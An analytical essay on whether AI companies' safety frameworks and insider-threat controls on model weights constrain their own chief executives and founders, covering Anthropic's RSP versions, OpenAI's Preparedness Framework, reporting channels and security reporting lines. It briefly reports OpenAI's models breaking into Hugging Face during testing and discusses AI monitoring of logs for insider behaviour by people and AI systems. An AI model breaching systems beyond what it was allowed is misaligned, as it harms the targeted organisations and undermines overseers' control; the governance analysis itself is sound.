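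The definitions also overlap. Someone who has no access today but can request it is a basic insider because she lacks access, and a sophisticated one because she can ask for it. Anthropic promised to mitigate the risk from basic insiders and placed the risk from sophisticated ones out of scope, so she is both in and out of scope. Where the RSP was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The chief executive could therefore have decided whether the exclusion covered him. Anthropic also said it would aim to clarify ambiguities in its next update, and Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording.

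Authorized access to model weights may cover only some uses of them. Habryka noted that a person may have permission to use the weights on one machine but not to move them to another or work on them without extensive logging. An executive with only the first permission could still commit a security breach by copying the weights, even though her access to them was authorized.

### Why "out of scope" does not mean "uncontrolled"

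Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 standard before it could deploy a sufficiently dangerous model. If a group was out of scope, the company could meet the standard without showing that it was highly protected against that group. The controls still applied, however. Anthropic's two-party rule for the weights, as the company described it, made no exception for sophisticated insiders, who have the most reason to use the procedure. Karnofsky made a similar point on LessWrong, writing that Anthropic could still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident.

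Executives' accounts also remained partly within the standard because it covered organized criminals, who often get into companies by taking over employees' accounts. Requiring a second person's approval to stop thieves from using the chief executive's account would also stop the chief executive if she acted alone.

The RSP also had a separate standard for how people use models, and Anthropic counted its own employees as users. Before giving trusted users a version of a model with reduced safeguards, the company had to show that other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, gave equivalent assurance. An executive who used a helpful-only model at her desk would not need to steal it, so the exclusion in the security standard would be irrelevant. Her use would fall under the rules for trusted users, which the footnote did not change.

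Because of the exclusion, Anthropic did not have to show that its controls would defeat someone who could request access, though it still had to plan audits of its security program and tests by expert attackers. Auditors could confirm that every request for the weights had received a second approval without examining whether the approvers felt free to refuse their chief executive. Anthropic may have tested this anyway, and it had committed in the footnote to strengthening its insider protections as it prepared for higher security levels.

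### How the wording changed in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 and replaced the detailed security standard with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and one of what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The body of the policy no longer defines basic and sophisticated insiders, and the exclusion appears only in the changelog's account of May 2025. Because Anthropic built the ASL-3 protections under the exclusion, its plan to maintain them is not a promise to stop people who can request access.

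The same version contains Anthropic's most direct published statement about leaders. For models that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with "maximal levels of access" would not be significantly enabled to cause catastrophic harm. It expects this to require an internal usage policy and strong controls or monitoring for employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO."

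The recommendation is broader than the 2025 footnote, which was about stealing weights. It also covers internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, and unauthorized changes to models. If the harm could be catastrophic, it would apply to a chief executive who never copied the weights but used an unrestricted model or had someone train a secret loyalty into it.

However, the sentence is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, which the company writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following. Its own plan for the same kind of model is to collect logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behavior by insiders, both people and AI systems. The plan doesn't distinguish insiders by rank. An AI that read every log could notice an executive's unusual request as easily as an engineer's, but the plan doesn't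 specify who would receive the alert.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi approved of the rewritten policy's security provisions and read them as requiring protection against insider threats and recommending that the industry extend this protection to chief executives. The policy does make that recommendation, but thezvi somewhat overstates the requirement, because the plan to search logs for insiders' behavior applies only once a model reaches a certain level of capability.

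Later versions kept the sentence about the chief executive but changed the capability level that triggers it. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as of July 8, a model reaches that level if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Anthropic specified that steady overall progress would not count, even if only AI tools kept it from slowing down. AI could therefore be doing much of a company's research without triggering the recommendation about chief executives.

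The recommendation can become a commitment in two situations. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it commits to requiring a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations, and to delaying development as needed. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it commits to matching or exceeding their overall reduction of risk. Neither commitment would apply in a close race with less careful rivals, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for separating the lists.

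Anthropic now describes its security controls in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The first, from February 2026, has a section on the security of model weights. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations. If a report described a rule that everyone needs a second approval to open the weights, a private exemption for a founder would be a deviation, and Anthropic would have to disclose the exemption if it considered it noteworthy.

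## Who can approve an exception or change the policy?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive helps decide whether a dangerous model's safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's chief executive shares that decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and he needs the board's approval to change the policy. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he chooses, can make either decision after hearing from an advisory group, subject to oversight by the board. These procedures cover decisions about models, and neither company identifies in its safety framework who may grant a person an exception to the controls on model weights.

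### Who decides that the safeguards suffice

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The draft then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make "the ultimate determination" about whether the risk assessment is adequate and about any resulting plans for development or release.

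Anthropic's phrase "CEO and RSO" most naturally means that both must agree, so the RSO could block a release by refusing. That would make the RSO the only person below the board whose consent the chief executive needs. But Anthropic describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff" and doesn't specify in the policy who designates them. A member of staff ordinarily works under the chief executive, so the RSO's refusal is a weaker check than a refusal from someone who doesn't report to him.

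The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, must approve a Risk Report only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis means arguing that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the danger that other companies' AI already poses. For example, the board and the trust would have to approve if Anthropic justified releasing a risky model on the grounds that a rival had already released an equally capable one. If Anthropic argued instead that its own safeguards made the model safe enough, the chief executive and the RSO could decide without them. The RSO probably judges whether the marginal argument plays a "major" role, since the RSO makes the judgment calls on interpreting the policy. The two officers therefore have some influence over whether their decision needs anyone else's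 approval.

The board and the trust used to hear about these decisions earlier. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the chief executive and the RSO had to share a decision to deploy a model with both bodies "before moving forward." They now have to share it "promptly" after they approve a Risk Report. The change may have come about because Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports at intervals instead of preparing a report for each decision. Even so, directors who hear beforehand can object in time to affect the decision. If Anthropic starts using a powerful model internally between two Risk Reports, it must explain in the next one how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

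OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI describes as an internal group of company leaders from different functions, oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends the safeguards that a model needs. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person he designates, approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

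The SAG has been advisory from the start. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set it up to help the leadership and the board prepare for safety decisions, and put it in charge of a fast-track process for emergencies. It lacks the veto that Anthropic's RSO appears to have. Rejecting the SAG's advice could embarrass Sam Altman, especially if the board's committee asked to see the advice, but the group couldn't stop him from doing so.

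In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that determinations about its models "may be reviewed" with the SAG. On a strict reading, someone at OpenAI chooses which determinations the group sees, so a leader who expected an unwelcome recommendation could avoid asking for one. A milder reading is that OpenAI makes many routine determinations, such as finding that a small model poses no new danger, and sends only the important ones to the group. The phrase comes from a blog post that summarizes the company's practices and doesn't amend the framework. One word is weak evidence, but OpenAI could easily have written "must be reviewed" if the review were compulsory.

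Google DeepMind has relied on committees. In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that corporate governance bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council would review and approve its response when a model neared a dangerous level of capability. The phrase "such as" leaves open which body decides. These councils sit within Google, so they bind a leader only if that leader can't replace or overrule their members. Google DeepMind does have one structural advantage over the two younger companies, because its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has a superior at Google who could refuse him. The same problem still applies to Google's own chief executive.

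### Approving a model and approving a person

Approving a release means deciding that a model is safe enough for some group of people to use, while approving access means deciding that a particular person may open the weights, run a helpful-only version or hold an administrator's account. A company could follow its release procedure perfectly and decide never to release a dangerous model, while one of its founders regularly used the unrestricted version.

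OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, reports the company's conclusion that Astra, its flagship, was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Preparedness Framework applies most to work inside the company at the Critical level, where it requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Those safeguards might well limit what employees can do with Astra. But the commitment is to minimize the risk sufficiently, and OpenAI Leadership approves or rejects the SAG's view of what is sufficient. The decision about Astra's rating also doesn't settle whether Altman himself may run the model without its safeguards.

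Anthropic's policy mentions exceptions for people in one place. The company plans to keep "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards," the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, but it doesn't specify who grants the exemptions. Its 2024 plans included vetting outside partners who needed looser safeguards. Anthropic would judge how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial the intended use was, and the vetting would itself make up for the relaxed safeguard. If the company applied the same test to its own chief executive, it isn't obvious who at Anthropic could freely assess his trustworthiness.

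A proposal to release a model goes up to the chief executive, while a request to access the weights goes to a second party. For most engineers, that second party would be a peer or somebody senior, but every employee who could approve the chief executive's request is a subordinate.

The table sets the two kinds of decision beside each other. A dash leaves the point open.

| | Releasing a model | Opening a model's weights |
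|---|---|---|
| Who decides at Anthropic | Chief executive and RSO; also the board and the trust if marginal risk plays a major role | A second party, whose rank Anthropic doesn't specify |
| Who decides at OpenAI | "OpenAI Leadership," on the SAG's recommendation | "approvers as defined by policies" |
| Who decides at Google | Corporate governance bodies, in the 2025 edition | — |
| Who could grant exceptions | At Anthropic until February 2026, the chief executive and the RSO | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies |
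| What the company publishes | Risk Reports at Anthropic; posts such as the one on Astra at OpenAI | General descriptions of the controls |

Anthropic's power to grant exceptions, listed in the table, came with conditions. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and the RSO could approve interim measures that were faster or simpler to implement. The measures had to provide "the same level of assurance," and the two officers had to share their plan with the board and the trust. Anthropic gave the example of storing the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network. If no interim measure could reduce the risk enough, the company would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

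A private exemption for a founder would have been hard to fit under that clause, since letting one person skip the second approval gives less assurance than the rule it replaces. Someone could still have argued that a founder who could request access was a sophisticated insider, whom the standard no longer had to stop, so the exemption did not weaken the standard. The 2026 rewrite removed the clause along with the fixed list of required safeguards. The company must still report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next Risk Report, but a deviation could be up to six months old by then.

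Staff who suspect an improper exception can report it through Anthropic's process for possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they prefer. The process offers more than one recipient, including the RSO and an executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the report is about the RSO's conduct, one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no matching provision for reports about the chief executive, though Anthropic also has a separate, more detailed document on reporting. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports of possible breaches, substantiated or not, so it should eventually hear about a complaint against him.

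### Who can rewrite the rules

Anthropic's procedure for amending its policy is the stricter of the two whose terms are public. The chief executive and the RSO propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences in a change log. In 2025 it made a slightly stronger promise, to publish changes before they took effect. The chief executive therefore can't rewrite the RSP alone, and he can't secretly rewrite it with the board's help unless the company breaks its promise to publish.

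That protection covers only the RSP, which contains few rules about who may open the weights. The two-party rule appears in Anthropic's 2025 report on ASL-3. In the RSP, the company says it plans to keep protections at least as robust as those it had then, but that "specifics may change." The plan to log all critical development work and search the logs for worrying behavior is also outside the RSP, in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of public goals that is "subject to change." Anthropic shares the roadmap with the board and the trust, but the clause requiring the board's approval covers changes to the RSP.

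A chief executive who briefly relaxed the two-party rule would therefore not have amended the RSP and would not need the board's approval. He would arguably have broken the plan to keep protections as robust as before, and the company would have to disclose the change if it considered it noteworthy. These obstacles depend on someone noticing the change and being willing to call it noteworthy.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a looser procedure. The SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. OpenAI Leadership then decides, as it does with the SAG's other recommendations, under the oversight of the board's committee. Altman doesn't need the consent of anyone below the board, and the framework doesn't require the board to approve an amendment in advance. He would at least have to persuade or overrule the SAG, so its members would know what he had done.

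OpenAI also has the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law. When OpenAI (2026) announced it in May, the company said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. Nobody outside the company has to agree to it. The two documents overlap in places, but this duty applies to the framework that the company adopts under the law. If OpenAI changed only the Preparedness Framework, it might not have to tell anyone.

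Anthropic makes the same division, calling the RSP voluntary and handling legal requirements in a separate compliance framework. The company could therefore, in principle, stop using the document that gives the board the most power over amendments.

### What the companies have changed so far

The companies have changed their frameworks often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the RSP since September 2023, five of them within 134 days in 2026. It published each with some explanation, which is good evidence that it keeps its promise to give notice. Outsiders have found out less about how the board reached its decisions.

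In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest safety tests three days after a three-month deadline, and in the new version of the policy it extended the interval to six months. It explained that short intervals lead to rushed, lower-quality tests, and that the delay had given its teams time for better ones. The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the delay voluntarily, but a deadline constrains a company less when the people who missed it can propose a longer one.

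OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The argument for such a clause is that one company's caution achieves less once the same danger is available elsewhere. But OpenAI makes these judgments itself, and competitive pressure will be greatest when it has to make them.

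Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause in a footnote to the rule on amendments. Under it, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

The amendment that narrowed Anthropic's promise about insiders took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the company activated ASL-3. To activate it, the chief executive and the RSO had to determine that Anthropic met the security standard, which the amendment had made easier to meet. Under the policy, the same two officers propose amendments and judge compliance, so the board was the only body that had to approve the change but would not later make that judgment.

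A sceptic will conclude that the company weakened its standard because it couldn't meet it. The timing is also consistent with a company that measured itself carefully against its own standard for the first time and found that the old wording promised more than it had meant. The changelog doesn't record what the board asked or what the trust advised, which might have helped an outsider choose between these explanations. Karnofsky admitted that he didn't know why the footnote had its exact wording, which suggests loose drafting more than a careful plan to exempt anybody, though a loosely drafted rule also gives poor protection.

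The largest change came in February 2026. Version 2.2 had committed Anthropic to pause training of a sufficiently capable model until the required security was in place. Version 3.0 replaced that pledge with commitments to delay that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), gives several reasons. Tests had not shown clearly when a model crossed a threshold, leaving what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity." Governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to reach some of the higher levels of security. The policy adds that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

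Anthropic writes that it could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance became easy, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose. That is a fair point in its favor, since a commitment that is openly weakened is easier to criticize than one that is kept in name but requires little. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, partly agrees in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, preferring honest commitments to ones that a company won't keep. GovAI also notes that the new system still relies largely on what Anthropic reports about itself, and worries that other companies will use the rewrite to justify weakening their own commitments.

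Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before the pledge had ever forced it into a costly pause. If a chief executive can propose removing a rule and the board can approve the removal, the rule constrains him only as far as the board is willing to refuse. Anthropic's board may have examined the proposal to drop the pledge closely and agreed with it on the merits, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

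Some amendments have tightened the rules. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July, however, it reduced internal openness. The company had shared unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but the new rule required it to share them with at least 200 employees and give the rest a version with minimal redactions. The company said it needed to compartmentalize sensitive information as it grew. That is ordinary good security, but it also leaves fewer people able to compare what the company does with what its leaders have approved.

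OpenAI's next change came after its own models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, with Astra by then close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The breach happened during testing, before any release. The 2025 framework required safeguards at that stage only for models at the Critical level, and for models one level down it focused on deployment. A version that covered testing properly would have to address who may run an unrestricted model inside the company and who may approve it. The rewrite is therefore the most natural place for OpenAI to state whether its rules on internal access apply to its chief executive.

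## Who appoints the heads of security, and whom do they answer to?

OpenAI's management has repeatedly changed who runs its safety framework, and neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's requires board approval to remove a head of security. A founder who wanted an exception to the access controls, such as a private copy of a model, would need someone to carry it out. The head of security would probably be among the first people in a position to refuse, and the founder might be able to fire her.

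### OpenAI's security chief and its heads of preparedness

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, joined the company in October 2024, according to the November 2026 Reuters report that NDTV carried. The best evidence of how he works with the company's leaders comes from employees, who told Frenkel and colleagues that he and Greg Brockman make many of the daily security decisions while Sam Altman stays at a distance (*New York Times*, September 29, 2026; also in DT Next).

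This doesn't establish that Stuckey reports to Brockman or that Brockman could dismiss him. But if the employees are right, Brockman helps run controls that ought to bind him as a founder. If Brockman asked for unusual access to a model, Stuckey would have to judge a request from someone he settles security questions with every day. Altman is less involved in security, so he has fewer chances to shape the controls in his own favor, but he may also be slower to notice if a colleague did so.

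A third executive, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, had recently taken charge of an effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems, two people told Reuters. One of the two people said that in August he moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. A security chief without authority over product teams might have waited a long time for that many engineers. But security work can delay products, which Sottiaux is also responsible for, so he has to weigh the two against each other himself.

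More is public about the people who have run OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks under the company's safety framework. Its first head, Aleksander Mądry, set it up in 2023. *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* (Palazzolo, July 2024) reported that OpenAI had moved him to another role in its research organization and that leadership had told staff the week before. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela then led the team until he left it in 2025. OpenAI did not publicly announce either change at the time.

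A third head, Dylan Scandinaro, no longer held the post by August 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). Engadget initially reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, but apologized for the error after OpenAI denied it. OpenAI said that its research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

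People change jobs often at fast-growing companies, and there is no evidence that any of the three left the post because they refused an executive's request. But when the post changes hands this often within three years, each head has little time to build the standing needed to refuse an executive. The turnover also shows that management can move the person responsible for this work without having to explain the decision to outsiders.

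OpenAI, by contrast, rotates the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group on one-year terms, which the company says balance continuity with fresh perspectives. A fixed term can protect an officer, since a displeased executive might wait for it to end, but only if nobody can cut it short. Even then, a leader who wants another year may have a reason to please whoever decides on renewals.

### The officers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

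In October 2024 Anthropic named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Anthropic doesn't name the officer in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, so the document doesn't show whether Kaplan still has the post. The policy would allow either a founder or a recent hire to hold the post.

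A founder who serves as RSO is harder for the chief executive to push aside, because he probably has a large shareholding, the respect of the staff and a long relationship with the directors. A hired RSO has less protection. But a founder also belongs to the group whose access an outsider would want checked. Kaplan could refuse Dario Amodei more easily than an ordinary employee could, but he would be less likely to see his fellow founders, or himself, as a risk.

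The RSO's duties make independence more important. The officer approves decisions about models, oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources, and receives reports of possible breaches. If a breach came from a staff shortage that the RSO had accepted, he would receive a complaint about his own work.

The policy's governance section gives Anthropic's head of security no role. The company's clearest public statement about oversight of its security program is in its October 2024 plans, which included an Executive Risk Council "sponsored by executive leadership" that would periodically review whether the program met the company's obligations. The council is a sensible way to get senior attention and money for security, but a poor check on senior people because it depends on the executives who sponsor it.

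Anthropic may since have disclosed more about whom its security chief answers to. On October 27, 2026, thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had filed its S-1, the document a company submits to American regulators before selling shares to the public. An S-1 describes a company's executives and board, so it could include this information.

Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so its head of security could in principle answer either to Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, or to Google's security organization. In the second case, Hassabis couldn't dismiss a head of security who refused him. The councils in Google's 2025 safety framework may also offer some protection, since a leader who wanted a more favorable decision from a council would have to replace or persuade several people, which is harder to do quietly than reassigning one officer.

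### What happened to employees' warnings at OpenAI

Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had been raising security concerns since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The staff took those concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense.

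The two employees who warned about test monitoring before the Hugging Face incident told the *Times* that OpenAI added no security measures in response. Staff also asked about weaknesses in the software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. Two employees told Frenkel and colleagues that the company dismissed such questions or acted on them too slowly. The reporters saw some of the messages, so this account is stronger than one based only on unnamed people's memories.

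Outsiders described similar treatment. Researchers at Hacktron, a security company, used a rival's AI model to break into OpenAI's systems in July and told OpenAI how they had done it. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, said his team's report of a serious flaw stalled in OpenAI's official program until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, all of whom he said were responsive.

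OpenAI disputes the general picture. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the *Times* that the company takes security reports seriously, has internal channels for safety concerns and acted immediately on the flaws that outside researchers found. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development. The company told Reuters that it now reviews the security of its internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive work. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI said it was planning another internal "security sprint." The day before the *Times* article appeared, it had said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns its own researchers had raised. Its leaders have therefore acted on an internal warning at least once, even though it meant holding back a product.

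These warnings were about spies, hackers and badly monitored models. None of the reported warnings accused an executive of misusing access, so they don't show how OpenAI would handle such a complaint. Staff had to persuade the same executives who set the release schedule, and when the executives said no, staff could go to the board or the press. Some had reached the board, but according to Reuters' sources, that did not convince them that management had changed its priorities.

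### The Aschenbrenner case and the cuts to the insider-risk team

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, is the best-known example of an employee who took a security warning past management. *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* report from July 2024 republished by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, gives the background. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about its technology from an employee forum. Executives told the staff that April and informed the board. They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

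According to Reuters, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some directors after the hack. He argued that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about why he was fired. He said the company fired him for leaking other information, and he argued that the dismissal was politically motivated. On a podcast, he said it came after he had raised his concerns with the board (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that the company appreciated those concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation." She added that OpenAI disagreed with how he described its security, and that it had dealt with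 the hack and told the board about it before he joined.

Public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Aschenbrenner himself says OpenAI cited the leak as its reason, so the company may have enforced an ordinary rule. It may also have enforced the rule more harshly because of the memo. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar information. Someone independent of management could have made that comparison before the dismissal took effect. A company can arrange this by requiring a director to review the dismissal of anyone who has recently brought a concern to the board. The review would also protect the company by giving it evidence besides its own word.

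An employee who saw a founder copying a model would remember that a man who went to the board about security later lost his job. Even if OpenAI fired him entirely for the leak, the case might lead her to keep quiet.

A year later, OpenAI fired members of its insider-risk team, which watches for theft by employees and works to keep model weights from reaching outsiders, according to a 2025 report by The Information relayed in Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. OpenAI confirmed the changes to The Information. Companies reorganize such teams for many reasons, including poor performance and changing threats, and nobody has reported that the team was investigating an executive. OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann has since pointed to the company's recent actions as evidence of its security program "doing its job."

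The episode is still relevant to leaders because a chief executive who wanted less scrutiny could leave the head of security in place and approve a reorganization of the analysts who read the alerts. From outside, it would look the same as an honest reorganization.

### Reporting a breach by the chief executive at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about what happens when an employee suspects a breach of its safety policy. Staff can report anonymously and choose who receives the report. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any confirmed problem, document its findings and protect the reporter from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

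The policy guarantees that a director will receive reports about the RSO, but not reports about the chief executive. Suppose an engineer discovers that the chief executive has a private exemption from the second approval. She could report this to the RSO, who may be the chief executive's friend and fellow founder, or to another executive, who probably works for the chief executive. The company would then investigate, but the policy doesn't specify who would run an investigation of the chief executive.

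The board would hear about her report in its next quarterly update. It would hear sooner only if the company determined that the report was substantiated and involved a material safety risk, and the chief executive's subordinates could be the ones deciding that. In the worst case, a director might first learn of the exemption almost three months after the engineer reported it, with a note that the company had found nothing wrong. That is still much better than never learning of it, and a chief executive who knew about the quarterly updates would have to expect questions.

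Her report might also fall outside the channel, which covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the two-party rule isn't part of that policy. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI, examined an earlier version of Anthropic's detailed reporting policy and stressed that it was not a complete whistleblowing policy. Illegal acts and other misconduct came under different policies, which Anthropic had not yet published. AIWI also found that the channel appeared to be open to some outside partners, such as organizations that evaluate the models, and that it used a tool from NAVEX, an outside company, for anonymous reports.

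According to its log of policy updates, Anthropic gave staff a new version of the detailed policy in February 2026 and published it in March. The new version adds ways to report and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking informally is useful when the suspect is a chief executive, since an engineer who isn't sure what she saw may be unwilling to start by accusing him. Anthropic could close the remaining gap in the main policy by adding "or the CEO" to the sentence that guarantees that reports about the RSO go to a director.

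Roughly once a year, the company also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could check that reports reached the board on schedule, or that Anthropic handled a complaint about its chief executive on time, but would not judge whether the company had decided the complaint correctly.

### What an independent reporting line changes

A security chief who can lose her job for refusing a request has a personal reason to grant it. Suppose she considers only her own interests when a founder makes an improper request. If she refuses, there is a probability *p* that she loses her job, at a cost *L*. If she complies, there is a probability *q* that someone independent finds out, at a cost *H* in legal fees and a ruined career. She does better by refusing only when

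q × H > p × L.

Suppose a founder asks the head of security to bypass the company's access controls. She would lose $5 million if she were fired, mostly in shares she has yet to receive, and $10 million if she complied and were found out. If the founder can dismiss her at will, refusing might carry a 40% chance of being fired. If nobody outside management reads the logs, complying might carry a 5% chance of being found out. Refusing then costs her $2 million on average and complying costs $500,000, so she complies.

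If the board had to consent to her dismissal, *p* might fall to 10%, and refusing would cost $500,000, the same as complying. If alerts about executives' access also went straight to a director, *q* might rise to 50%, and complying would cost $5 million. In this example the alerts do more than the job protection, because they would make refusing the better choice even if the founder could still dismiss her at will. Other figures would give a different balance. The calculation also omits her conscience, which may well be enough to make her refuse, though a company can't show that to outsiders as it can a reporting line.

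Chief audit executives, who run companies' internal audits, have a similar problem, because they inspect operations that the chief executive controls. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, addresses this by dividing the reporting line. The chief audit executive usually reports to the chief executive on everyday administration and to the board on the substance of her work. The board approves her audit plan and meets with her without other executives present. It also authorizes her appointment and removal, so the chief executive can't remove her on his own over findings he disagrees with.

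A company can't simply copy this arrangement for its head of security. An auditor mostly examines what has already happened, whereas a security chief makes operational decisions every day and needs engineers to carry them out. A board committee that meets a few times a year can't supervise that work. Making a security chief very hard to remove is also risky, because she holds some of the most powerful access in the company and could misuse it. If she were merely bad at the job, the weights would be poorly protected until she could be dismissed.

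A more practical arrangement would have the security chief report to management day to day but require a board committee's consent to dismiss her or cut her pay. She would meet the committee alone, and it would automatically receive any senior leader's request for access to the weights. Internal auditors could separately test whether executives follow the same access procedure as everyone else, without any change in who runs security. These measures all depend on directors being willing to refuse the chief executive.

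The consent rule would also have to cover more than dismissal. OpenAI reassigned Mądry, so a rule against firing the head of Preparedness would not have applied to him. Protecting the head of security would not have kept the members of the insider-risk team in their jobs either. To constrain a leader, the board would need a say over transfers, large budget cuts and reorganizations of the staff who monitor access, or at least advance notice of them.

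## Are insider-risk programs aimed at ordinary staff rather than leaders?

As far as public evidence shows, insider-risk programs mostly target ordinary staff. Insiders are usually defined as anyone with authorized access, including a chief executive. But the known cases at AI companies involve employees who sought access to things outside their jobs, and much of the behavior that exposed them would look normal in a leader. Several researchers think companies are therefore neglecting their most dangerous insiders, though there are serious objections to this view, some from the same researchers.

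### Whom the definitions cover

The National Insider Threat Task Force and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, define an insider by access rather than rank. Under either definition, a chief executive with a badge and a login is an insider, and so is a contractor who can open the company's files.

RAND's research treats leaders both as possible insider threats and as targets for spies. Its 2024 study of model weights listed attacks that executives approve, although its detailed measures against insiders mostly concern the people who handle the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's method to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It describes five levels of protection, with a formal insider-threat program starting at the third. The experts consulted for it thought that attackers at every skill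 level could feasibly use human spying and exploit weaknesses in a company's personnel and procedures. Its opening chapter mentions executives because, like researchers, they carry critical knowledge in their heads, so a spy might befriend or overhear them and the company has to protect them.

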